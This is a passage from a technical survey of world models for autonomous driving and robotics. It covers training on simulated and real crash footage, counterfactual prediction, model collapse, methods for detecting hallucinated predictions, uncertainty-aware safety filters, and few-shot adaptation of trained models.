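Joint training works only if the network applies the same rule to both kinds of image. It could instead learn that cars leave the road only in scenes that look like CARLA. The researchers did not rule this out in training, but they tried to stop the simulated clips from worsening the model's predictions of ordinary driving. They hid the car's future path in half of the NAVSIM clips, so the model also learned to predict what a normal driver would do. They always supplied the path for the simulated clips. A random swerve can't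 be predicted from the earlier images, so without the path the model might have learned that cars sometimes swerve for no reason.

They also changed the training to put more weight on motion. This type of model learns by removing noise from video. When there is little noise, it can restore a frame by averaging the neighbouring ones, without learning how anything moves. The researchers therefore drew two-thirds of the training examples from the noisier half of the noise range, up from one half. They also added a second loss that compares the change between frames in the prediction with the change in the true video, over several time intervals.

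ReSim used 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which was absent from the model's training data, to test how well the model follows a requested path. A separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video, and the error is the distance between that path and the requested one. The table also shows a second test, in which the model helped choose between two driving policies.

| Model | Path error | Policy-choice score |
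|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Real video, or always the better policy | 0.58 | 94.2 |

Real videos have a path error of 0.58 because the network that estimates the path is imperfect. The simulated clips cut the error above that level by more than half, from 0.60 to 0.28. This is slightly surprising, since the test paths came from safe human driving, which the real footage already covered well. Random steering probably helps because it breaks the usual link between a situation and the driver's response, so the model has to use the path to predict what comes next.

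The path errors don't show whether ReSim handles dangerous actions correctly, and there is no real video of those actions to compare with. Instead, 15 people each answered 40 questions by choosing among anonymous videos from Vista, ReSim and the version without simulated clips. ReSim won by a large margin on both realism and following the path. This is good evidence that the simulated clips improved control of the car in real scenes. It is weaker evidence that ReSim predicts the consequences correctly, because people can see whether a car left the road but can't check how a real collision would have unfolded. The paper also shows failures, including a car that wrongly crosses a parapet.

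The policy-choice test used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed and the other succeeded. ReSim generated a video of each policy's planned path, and a network trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other violations rated the videos. Always using the same policy would have scored about 47. Judging by the scores, ReSim chose the better path in roughly 79% of scenes, compared with 74% without the simulated clips. Vista's score comes from its own way of rating paths, so it isn't a direct comparison of the videos. Averaging the two planned paths scored 66.8, so much of the available gain didn't require a model trained on crashes.

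In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a different kind of simulated failure. They used partly trained driving programs and scripted disturbances to cause mistakes, then let the consequences play out. At every step, an expert program recorded what it would have done instead and how promising the situation was. The data therefore contain both the result of a mistake and the way to avoid it. Their planner uses a world model trained on these data to predict the return of each manoeuvre, then subtracts a penalty for the risk of collision.

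Training also discourages the risk estimate from rising when the car brakes harder. This prevents one kind of absurd prediction, but harder braking may really increase the risk when a lorry is following closely. On CARLA's test routes, SAFER completed 95% of the distance on average, the most of any method compared. But it received a bird's-eye view directly from the simulator, so the visual gap never arose. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work with cameras on a real road.

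### Real accidents from dashcams

Dashcam videos of accidents look real and show what actually happens in a crash. The researchers who tested Vista and GEM used such videos to train what they call a neutral world model, one biased towards neither safe endings nor crashes. They combined 7,700 clips of routine city driving from the nuScenes dataset with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 showed crashes and 1,745 showed ordinary driving earlier in the same videos. Without the ordinary MM-AU clips, the model could treat the look of dashcam footage as a sign of an imminent crash.

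Most clips showed a car driving straight ahead or hardly moving, so the researchers repeated the clips with turns five times. After that, crashes made up 41% of the training examples. Dashcams don't record a car's path, so the researchers estimated it from the video, which makes these paths less accurate than those in nuScenes.

Much as WorldReforge did for objects in robot grasps, the researchers also gave more weight to other road users, who often fill a small part of the image. The loss is

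L = E[ λ Σ W (ẑ − z)² ], with W = 1 + A

where z is the true latent video, ẑ is the model's estimate, λ depends on the amount of noise, and A is positive where a box around a road user affects the latent. Every part of the image keeps a weight of at least 1, so the model still has to predict the background.

The extra weight may be small. The paper scales A so that its squares add up to 1 over each channel of the latent video, which has 64,000 positions. If a vehicle's box evenly covers 2% of those positions, A is 1/√1,280 inside it, and an error there counts only about 3% more than one in the background. For a pedestrian who covers 0.1%, it counts 12.5% more. In tests, the loss helped generated vehicles and pedestrians follow prescribed boxes, and pedestrians improved more. The researchers don't report its separate effect on predicted collisions, so the accident videos are probably the main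 reason for the results below.

| Model | Accidents, 0.5 s before impact | Ordinary dashcam clips | Routine nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | At most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | At most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | At most 1% |

The figures are the share of generated videos that show a collision. The neutral model's rate was far lower on ordinary clips from the same dashcam videos, so its high rate on accidents does not just reflect a general tendency to generate collisions. But the 8% rate on ordinary clips is based on only 50 clips, so its uncertainty range is about 3% to 19%.

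The 86% is harder to interpret because the models received the car's position at four later moments. The paper's figures imply that the first came about 0.8 seconds into the clip, so when a prediction started half a second before impact, all four positions came from after the crash. A sudden stop in the path could have revealed the collision, and a model trained on thousands of crashes could have learned to use this clue. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would blur such a stop but not remove it. Vista and GEM received the same paths but had no comparable crash training to learn the clue from.

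Even a false-collision rate of 1% is too high for some uses. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary driving clips ends in a crash, and the model detects 86% of crashes but also predicts a crash in 1% of safe clips. It would predict about 116 false crashes for every real one it detected. Such a model could not estimate how often a car will crash, although it might still be useful for comparing two paths from the same moment.

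### Which path should the car take?

The researchers tested that use on 200 NAVSIM scenes. In each scene, one of two driving policies planned a path that the benchmark scored above 0.9, and the other planned one that scored below 0.2. The neutral model generated a video of each path, and a formula rated it:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

T measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P measures whether its progress suits the traffic, and C measures how smooth the ride is. S is 1 unless the video shows the car coming within about half a metre of another road user. If that happens t seconds into the four-second video, S is t/8, so a near-contact after two seconds cuts the rating to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

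The paths chosen with the neutral model had an average benchmark score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. Because the losing paths scored between 0 and 0.2, the neutral model must have chosen correctly in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%. Both models used the same formula, so the difference comes from the videos. The candidate paths came from policies rather than recorded crashes, so the paths themselves could not reveal a collision, as the accident paths might have.

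The researchers then collected images from a human-driven van on a controlled route, pulling a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path. They varied the dummy's clothes, the snow on the ground and whether the dummy emerged from behind a parked car. Afterwards, they gave the models 60 images from six trials and used the formula to choose between carrying on and braking.

Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's videos led to the correct choice of carrying on for all 30 images, and the neutral model's did so for 27. The three errors came from the last image before the crossing, where braking was early but harmless. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model's videos led to braking all 30 times, and Vista's only 9 times. In one scene, the formula scored carrying on at 0.06 and braking at 0.98 with the neutral model's videos. With Vista's videos, it scored carrying on at 0.75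 and braking at 0.59, so the car would have kept going. The dummy stayed at a nearly constant distance in Vista's videos, although the van was supposed to be approaching it.

This is direct evidence that success bias can lead to a dangerous choice on real images, and that training on accidents can correct it. But the test was small and in some respects easy. Images from the same trial resemble one another, the van approached at only 2 to 4 metres per second, and the choice was always between two actions. The neutral model also needs about 23 seconds to generate four seconds of video, so it can't yet control a car in real time. It has only a front camera, so it can't predict a conflict that develops outside that camera's view.

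### An elephant on the road

Even a large collection of dashcam videos lacks many kinds of accident, so some companies generate unusual events with models trained on much broader data. In February 2026, Waymo announced a driving world model based on Genie 3, then Google DeepMind's general world model (Waymo, 2026). Waymo trained it further to produce lidar (distance measurements from a laser scanner) as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by giving the car a different path, rearranging the road and its users, or describing what they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant.

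Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, while Genie 3's training on a huge range of videos lets Waymo's model depict situations its fleet has never encountered. This is plausible for how those situations look. The videos of coloured balls and the forecasts of storms in unfamiliar oceans suggested that models can recombine things they have learned, and many videos show elephants or roads. It's less clear that the model can predict how an elephant reacts to a car braking beside it. Waymo's announcement illustrates the model with videos but gives no measurements of its accuracy.

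*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) uses generated video more conservatively. The method starts with a real recording and draws its lanes, traffic signs and vehicles as simple shapes. A video model trained on 20,000 hours of driving then turns the drawing into a new clip with different weather or lighting. A language model writes a description for each new clip, with instructions to keep the scene and actions the same. Each recording produces seven new clips, such as a snowy one, a foggy one and one at night.

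In this method, the real recording determines where everything goes and the video model supplies only the appearance. This reduces the opportunity for hallucinated dynamics, but a safe recording remains safe in all seven versions. To get dangerous scenes, someone has to supply a dangerous layout. Ren and colleagues also trained a model that estimates the layout from ordinary dashcam video, and demonstrated it on clips from a collision-prediction dataset.

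### What evidence can support a generated crash?

If a model has rarely seen a certain kind of event, its output isn't evidence of how that event would happen. Checks for visual quality don't solve this problem. Ren and colleagues used a vision-language model to check generated clips for faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, and it rejected 3% of the clips. Such a check could catch the van that disappears in front of the car, but it would probably accept a smooth video in which the car ahead speeds up just in time to avoid a crash, because nothing looks wrong.

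One solution is to take the motion from a source that researchers can check separately. The neutral world model can be given boxes that show where another road user will be in each frame. In 158 nuScenes scenes, a traffic model planned paths on which a vehicle or pedestrian came into conflict with the car. In the generated videos, vehicles moved sideways 96% as far as the boxes prescribed and pedestrians 84% as far. The boxes supply the dangerous manoeuvre, but the video model still has to invent what happens on impact, such as how the vehicles deform and where they end up. Following the boxes correctly is little evidence that the model gets the impact right.

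When the question concerns an event that really happened, the recording itself is the best evidence. Waymo describes using its model to replay a recorded drive with a different action, for example to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, explain why simply giving a world model the new action doesn't answer such a question. Let H be the images before the action changes, F the rest of the recording, a′ the new action, Y the resulting video, and w everything that was going on around the car. The usual method computes

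p(Y | H, a′) = Σ_w p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H)

whereas the question requires

p(Y | H, F, a′) = Σ_w p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F)

Suppose a car emerges from a side street on 2% of approaches. A perfect world model that receives only the images from before the car appears should show the car in 2% of its videos. But if the rest of the recording shows that the car did emerge, every video of what would have happened a moment later should include it. A video without the car shows a possible future, so it isn't a hallucination, but it is wrong about this drive.

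Real recordings can't show the outcome of an action nobody took, so Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in the CARLA simulator. They ran each of 186 scenes with the original action, with the new action, and with the new action but without the event. They scored one-second predictions by image similarity, from 0 for a perfect match with the run without the event to 1 for a perfect match with the true outcome. When a car emerged from a side street, Vista scored 0.29 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.25.

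The remedy estimates the distance to everything in the recording, moves the recorded pixels to where the camera would have seen them after the new action, and has the world model fill in the gaps. This raised the two scores to 0.75 and 0.74. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving the pixels. Across all the scenes, moving them and filling the gaps from the ordinary prediction gave 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the full method.

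The method assumes that other road users do exactly what they did in the recording. This is reasonable for only about a second, before people have time to react. If the car had braked five seconds earlier, the other driver might have waited, and the recording cannot show what would have happened next.

### Training on generated video

For another kind of evidence, Ren and colleagues trained networks on generated video to find lane markings, detect vehicles and plan a path, then tested them on real recordings. The table shows lane-finding accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, for networks trained on 2,000 real clips, alone or with 1,000 altered clips. The simple image filters imitate rain, fog and darkness by changing the pixels.

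| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| With simple image filters | 0.548 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| With generated video | 0.564 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.575 |

Generated video helped in every condition, but the simple filters achieved roughly half of the improvement or more. The benefit was smaller when the network had more real clips.

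For path planning, the researchers trained one network on 30,000 real clips and 90,000 generated ones. Its error was 1.183, compared with 1.182 for a network trained on 50,000 real clips alone. Generated video can therefore replace some real recordings, but it took 90,000 generated clips to match 20,000 real ones. It was more efficient to target specific situations, using up to 3,000 generated clips of sharp left turns and of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. These clips made up at most 2% of the training data, but they reduced the error in scenes with vulnerable road users from 0.774 to 0.692. The error across all scenes hardly changed.

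More generated video did not always help. Without any, the network's accuracy on one measure of vehicle detection in Waymo's public dataset was 0.446. Accuracy rose to 0.459 with half as many generated clips as real ones, but fell to 0.439 with equal numbers. Detection with several cameras showed a similar pattern on the same measure, but equal numbers worked best with a single camera on NVIDIA's own data. Developers apparently have to find the right proportion by testing on real recordings.

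These experiments involve only one round of generation, and the networks that learned from the output were not world models. The risk is greater when each world model trains on the output of the one before it. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse, and rare events are especially vulnerable to it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips, two of which show crashes, and a model learns this rate perfectly, so each clip it generates has a 0.2% chance of showing a crash. It generates 1,000 clips, and the next model trains only on those. The probability that none of them shows a crash is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, and if that happens, no later model in the chain can learn about crashes from its data. The probability that crashes have disappeared grows to about 54% after five rounds of this process and 71% after ten, even though every model reproduces the crash rate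 in its training data without error.

Keeping the real data in every training round prevents rare events from vanishing by chance, but it doesn't remove a success bias. If each round combines the original 1,000 clips with 1,000 generated ones, crashes can never fall below 0.1% of the training set, and they stay at 0.2% on average. But if each model turns half of the crashes it should generate into near misses, their average share settles at about 0.13%. To restore the missing crashes, or to add a kind that the original clips lack, developers need information from outside the loop, such as a physics simulator or recordings of new accidents.

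## Can hallucinations be detected as they happen?

More data can prevent some hallucinations, but no dataset covers every situation a robot or car will meet. A warning when a particular prediction is wrong would therefore help.

A planner needs the warning before it chooses an action, when the true future isn't yet available to compare with the prediction. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that a hallucinated latent is statistically ordinary, so the prediction itself may not reveal the error either. Many detectors therefore use indirect signs, either in the model's own computations or in how well a prediction fits the real transitions in the data. Others compare the prediction with the next observation, which means the warning comes late.

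### Signals from the model's own computations

Hansen and Wang compute three signals from an existing world model, without labels or further training. Let ẑ be the predicted next latent.

The round-trip residual decodes ẑ into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the latent has moved:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The tokenizer reproduces familiar scenes well, so a latent that represents a corrupted scene or an invented object should change more when the tokenizer reproduces it. The size of this change also guided the curiosity-driven data collection.

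Flow instability uses the denoising steps. After each step k, the dynamics model has an estimate x̂ₖ of the final, noise-free latent. The signal is the average movement of this estimate over the second half of the steps:

u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ − x̂ₖ₋₁‖

The estimate settles early if the past and the action largely determine the next latent, but keeps changing if they constrain it only weakly.

Inter-seed variance measures the disagreement between runs with different starting noise. For N predictions ẑᵢ with mean z̄, it is

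u_s = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − z̄‖²

All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is right. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the latent from one step to the next. A residual of 0.2 is large in a scene that changes by 0.1 per step and small in one that changes by 1.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout gain, which is the model's accuracy compared with repeating the last real frame. Higher signals went with worse rollouts.

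They also tested whether the signals could identify the tasks on which the model failed. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a task with the failure has a higher signal than one without it. A task counts as diverging if the rollout is no better than the repeated frame.

| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual / motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability / motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
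| Inter-seed variance / motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

Scene motion alone predicts divergence almost as well as the signals do, probably because of how divergence is defined. In a nearly still scene, the repeated frame is an almost perfect prediction, so even a tiny error makes the rollout worse than the repeated frame. Dividing by a small m also raises the signals in those scenes. Part of the 0.80 correlation may have the same cause, because the rollout gain also compares an error with the amount of motion. The results for ignored actions are stronger evidence for the signals, since all three beat motion by a wider margin than they do for divergence.

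These AUROCs compare whole tasks, so they show that the signals can identify environments the model handles badly, but a planner has to identify which step of which rollout is wrong. Rollout depth can mislead in the same way as motion, because errors grow with depth and even a step counter would look like a useful detector. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing predicted steps only with others at the same depth. Across ten training runs, dropping the 20% of steps with the lowest learned trust scores removed a modest 11.0% of the error.

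The round-trip residual, divided by motion, is higher in unfamiliar scenes. It averaged 1.3 on ten familiar tasks and 3.9 on the ten unseen ones. But it mostly reflects the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the dynamics model on random actions from the unseen tasks, its rollouts improved slightly and its predictions depended more on the action, yet the residual rose from 3.8 to 4.2.

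A tokenizer that replaces an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one could also pass the round-trip test, because decoding and re-encoding may leave the familiar maze unchanged. The starting frame is simpler to check because the real image is available to compare with its reconstruction.

### A network that points back to reachable states

MEND, the method of Alrasheed and colleagues, uses a separate network that learns only from real transitions. The world model stays frozen. It represents each image as 196 codes, one for each patch of the scene. MEND works as follows:

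1. **Training.** Take a real latent z and the real latent z′ that followed it. Add random noise ε of scale σ to get z′ + σε, and train a network s to output −ε/σ when given the noisy latent, z and σ.
2. **Detection.** Give the network a predicted latent ẑ instead. The squared length of its output, ‖s(ẑ | z)‖², is the warning score, which the researchers standardize against scores for predictions known to be accurate.
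3. **Localization.** Measure the length of the output separately for each patch. The patches with the longest outputs are the most suspicious.
4. **Correction.** Move the prediction to ẑ + σ²s, mainly in the suspicious patches, and repeat up to ten times while pulling it slightly back towards the original.

In training, the correction would exactly undo the noise, since σ² × (−ε/σ) = −σε. The network isn't given ε, so at best it can learn the average of −ε/σ for each noisy input, which is the gradient of the log probability of noisy real successors. This gradient, called the score, points towards states that are more likely to follow z. For small σ, if ẑ is at distance r from the nearest reachable state, the score is about r/σ² long, so multiplying it by σ² gives the movement needed to get back to that state.

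Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND in two simulated navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. Both environments are deterministic, so the researchers could use prediction error as a stand-in for hallucination, and they labelled the less accurate half of the predictions as hallucinated. MEND's AUROC was 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states.

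A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 can still miss most bad predictions and raise mostly false alarms. If the scores of good and bad predictions are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of good predictions catches only about a third of the bad ones. If one prediction in 50 is bad, about 12% of the warnings are correct.

MEND identified wrong patches with an average precision of 0.87 in PointMaze and 0.71 in Wall, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Errors in long rollouts are concentrated in a few places, such as around a misplaced agent. In those rollouts, the most suspicious fifth of the patches contained over 80% of the error, compared with about a third after a single step.

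The correction improved nearly every single-step prediction, but only slightly, reducing the average error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze. In rollouts, the effect of correcting only the first step soon disappeared. Correcting every step in Wall reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth, while the uncorrected error grew by 60% over the same steps. The researchers have not yet tested whether the correction leads to better plans.

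The gains are small because MEND can correct only part of an error. Real latents occupy a small part of the space of possible latents, which researchers call the data manifold and picture as a curved surface. If a prediction puts the agent halfway inside a wall, it lies off this surface, and the score points back to it. But a prediction that puts the agent in the wrong corridor cell is still on the surface, because the agent could really be in that cell, so the score is close to zero and provides almost no correction.

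MEND's score also ignores the action. It tests whether a state could follow z under any action, so it can't catch a state that only a different action could produce. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to detect such states with an inverse model, which guesses the action from the current and predicted latents and compares it with the action taken. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. They explain that the world model received the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions are usually consistent with that action. Giving the action to the score network didn't help either. They expect action checks to be more useful in random environments, but have not tested this.

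### Confidence maps for generated video

MEND never learns from the world model's actual mistakes. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, take the opposite approach with a method called C3. They train a small network, or probe, on a video model's internal features to predict which parts of each generated video will match the real one. For every small piece of the latent video, the probe outputs the probability q that the error is below some threshold. One version trains with the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the piece was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

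p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest at q = p. The probe therefore has no incentive to exaggerate its confidence. It also needs only one pass, whereas an ensemble of video models with billions of parameters would be very expensive.

C3 turns these probabilities into a heat map over the video. In one example, a robot reaches for a pot and a green object that was not in the scene appears in its gripper. The map marks the object in red, but it also marks areas hidden behind the robot's arm, where uncertainty is reasonable and the prediction may be correct. C3 only gives a warning, so a person or a planner has to decide whether to discard the clip. If they discard every clip with a red area, they will lose good predictions of partly hidden scenes.

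Mei and colleagues report that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the pieces given 80% confidence are accurate. However, a well-calibrated map can still fail to show where the errors are. If 95% of pieces are accurate, for example, a probe that outputs 95% everywhere is perfectly calibrated. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 for a version that accepts any threshold, so the maps are a fairly weak guide to the size of the error.

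The researchers also collected 50 real-robot recordings with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper decorations. In their examples, the maps highlighted the parts of the video that went wrong. But the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for data like the training set. Most of the examples show objects that appear, deform or change colour, which a viewer could spot without a map, so they are weaker evidence that the maps would flag a convincing video of a successful grasp that should have missed.

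### Changing the plan or taking over

Penalties for uncertainty can make a policy cautious while it trains in imagination. A detector can also help later, when the robot is choosing what to do. For example, Jing and Boularias's planner adds an autoencoder's reconstruction error to each plan's cost, so when a plan's error is high, the search tends to settle on a more familiar one.

A false alarm can then steer the robot away from a good plan that happens to be unfamiliar, and Jing and Boularias acknowledge this bias against unseen states. With the lowest penalty weight they tried, the robot pushing particles finished slightly further from its goal than with no detector (0.422 versus 0.391), though these are averages over only five scenes and the difference may be due to chance. They suspect that a heavy penalty can also outweigh the goal and make the search for a plan erratic.

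A stronger response is to take control away from the policy, as the UNISafe filter does in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). An ensemble predicts the next latent from the current latent and action, and UNISafe treats strong disagreement among its predictions like a known failure, such as a toppled block. If the policy's next action would lead to a state from which the robot might not avoid failure, a fallback policy takes over.

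The threshold for disagreement is set by conformal prediction. This method records the disagreement along held-out trajectories, takes a high value from each one and ranks these values. With 99 trajectories and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. This limits how often the filter flags trajectories like those in the training data, but gives no guarantee about how many hallucinations it will miss.

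The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In a simulated driving task, the calibrated filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 increased wrong rejections of safe states to 15%.

Seo and colleagues then measured how much interventions hindered a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

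| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter in the last row uses a measure that doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the environment. It prevented a few more failures but left 28% of attempts unfinished, and fewer attempts succeeded than with no filter. A filter that triggers on harmless randomness can therefore make a robot safer mainly by preventing it from finishing its tasks.

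Seo and colleagues also found that a detector should examine the action as well as the state. In the driving task, the resulting filter recognized only 56% of unsafe states when the detector estimated how common each latent was, and 87% when it assessed the latent and action together. In one of their examples, the simulated car enters a dangerous region absent from the data, and the model moves it instantly to a safe place. Because the predicted state looks normal, the error can be detected only by examining the step that led to it.

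### Waiting for the next observation

Even a detector that accounts for the action can fail if the environment changes in a way the robot can't observe. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble showed no unusual disagreement before the car hit an obstacle, presumably because all its networks had learned the ordinary speed and their inputs didn't reveal the change.

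The car's real movement did reveal the change. Cao and Bansal therefore compare each predicted latent ẑ with the latent z that the encoder infers once the next image arrives. They use recent errors ‖z − ẑ‖ to choose a radius q around the next prediction, then judge safety by the worst state within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

V estimates how safely the robot can continue from a state. When predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes, but q grows as predictions worsen, so the filter intervenes earlier.

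The radius is the 1 − α quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum, and α changes after every step. In the robot experiments, the target was for 20% of errors to exceed the radius. Each error that exceeded it lowered α by 0.04, which widened the radius, and each error within it raised α by 0.01. These adjustments balance when 20% of errors exceed the radius.

Cao and Bansal replayed recorded attempts on a real robot arm, which threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and let each filter intervene. When the world model received camera images ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best rival. In simulation, with similar disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy. Cao and Bansal's filter also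 left more tasks unfinished under these disturbances, because the original policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

Their filter reacts only after an error has appeared, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety. Domberg and Schildbach (2025) describe a method with a longer delay in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. They compare predictions with what happened over the following 16 steps and propose an emergency stop if the average error is too high. When they hit a flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the error rose clearly and then returned to normal.

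One of their simulations shows how hard it is to choose a threshold for such a stop. As a robot arm picked up a ball, the error briefly reached about 1.5 although nothing was wrong, then fell to 0.4 while the arm held the ball still. When the researchers simulated a fault in the elbow, the error rose to only about 1.0. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would already have stopped the healthy arm. Hansen and Wang addressed this problem by dividing the error by scene motion.

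### Is the model wrong, or the camera?

A mismatch between prediction and observation can also come from a faulty sensor. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, respond by trusting the model over the sensor. They define surprise as

D( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

where p is the model's prediction from the history h, q is its estimate after it also receives the observation x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an agent has several sensors, the method looks for the combination with the least surprise and ignores the rest. In the CARLA driving simulator, this kept the agent's reward high as up to five sensors failed, though at least one sensor always worked.

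With a single camera, the method rejects an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then tries a denoised version of the image. If that fails too, the agent acts on the world model's own predictions until it receives an acceptable image. A false alarm can therefore make the agent discard a good image and act on predictions that drift further from reality with each step. The researchers suggest that a car relying on these predictions could follow a cautious policy, such as pulling over.

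Cao and Bansal's filter responds to a mismatch in the opposite way, by relying less on the model. Each response suits its own tests, but either could do harm if the mismatch has the other cause. On the slippery patch, a method that rejects surprising sensor readings might discard the car's true position. *DreamLedger* (2026) takes a more careful approach, recording how earlier predictions turned out and using that record to decide where a robot should not rely on the model. It leaves out cases in which the model's error can't be separated from an error in sensing or in the robot's estimate of its own position.

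### The confident, ordinary mistake

Suppose a gripper closes three centimetres to the left of a piece of fruit, and a model trained almost entirely on successes predicts that the fruit rises with it. The predicted image resembles the training data, so it changes little when decoded and re-encoded. The denoising settles quickly, and every random seed gives the same result. MEND may not flag the prediction, because the robot could have reached the predicted state with a different action. An ensemble trained on the same successes will probably agree, and a confidence probe trained on few misses is unlikely to assign the prediction low confidence. Later in the rollout, disagreement may fall while the error persists, as Berger and colleagues found.

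The next camera image would expose this mistake, but only after the gripper had closed. That may be soon enough if the robot has missed a grasp and can try again, but not if a car has hit a pedestrian.

Observations also can't correct predictions about actions that the agent never takes. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a simple example with two possible first actions. The first always earns nothing. The second succeeds with probability p, but the world model predicts that it always fails. Every rollout in the model then earns nothing, so the two actions tie and the planner takes the first. The agent's record is identical whether p is 0 or 1, so no detector that relies on this record can find the error.

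The loss can be large. If p is 0.5 and the planner runs ten rollouts of each action in an accurate model, it chooses the second action 99.9% of the time and succeeds in about half of its attempts. With the wrong model it never succeeds, although every prediction it checks is correct.

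## How can a trained model be adapted to new conditions?

A detector can stop a robot from acting on a bad prediction, but the model will repeat the mistake until someone corrects it. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a little new data was enough to do this. A robot arm used a world model to choose each movement as it pushed a box to a marked goal, and it succeeded in 87% of attempts. The researchers then hid a weight on the right side of the box. The box looked the same but no longer moved straight when pushed, and the success rate fell to zero. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a small added correction on three attempts with the altered box, 24 camera frames in all. This raised the success rate to 90%.

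Adapting a model after deployment takes four steps, which repeat as conditions change:

1. Notice that outcomes no longer match the predictions.
2. Collect data under the new conditions.
3. Update the model, or the part of it that is wrong.
4. Check that the skills it had before still work.

Experiments often skip detecting a change in conditions, because the researchers know what they changed. Suliga and colleagues simply updated their correction after each of the first three attempts. A deployed robot would have to detect the change and rule out a faulty sensor, because training on bad readings could spoil a correct model.

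Most research concerns the third step. In few-shot adaptation, researchers train a model in advance so that a few observations are enough to correct it. Real-world fine-tuning starts with a model trained on recordings and improves it through practice. In continual learning, the updates never stop, so the model must also retain what it learned earlier.

### Training a model to be easy to correct

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a dynamics model that could be corrected with less than a second of experience. Each training example is a short piece of a recording, with M steps followed by K more. Training uses two updates, one inside the other.

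The inner update adjusts the weights θ to fit the first M steps:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(first M steps; θ)

where L is the prediction loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the size of the adjustment. The outer update then changes the original weights θ to reduce

L(next K steps; θ′)

The outer loss depends on the predictions made after the inner update, so training favours starting weights that a small amount of data can correct, even if they aren't the most accurate weights before the update.

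A model with a single weight shows why adapting in one gradient step takes training. Suppose the model predicts that a robot moves θ metres when told to move one metre. On carpet, θ = 1 is right, but on ice the robot moves only 0.6 metres. The gradient of the squared error at θ = 1 is then 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. With a step size of α = 0.1, one inner update gives θ′ = 0.92, which corrects only a fifth of the error. With α = 0.5, it gives exactly 0.6. Training on many surfaces can find a step size that works. A real network has many weights, so training also has to find starting weights from which one small update corrects for the friction without making other predictions worse.

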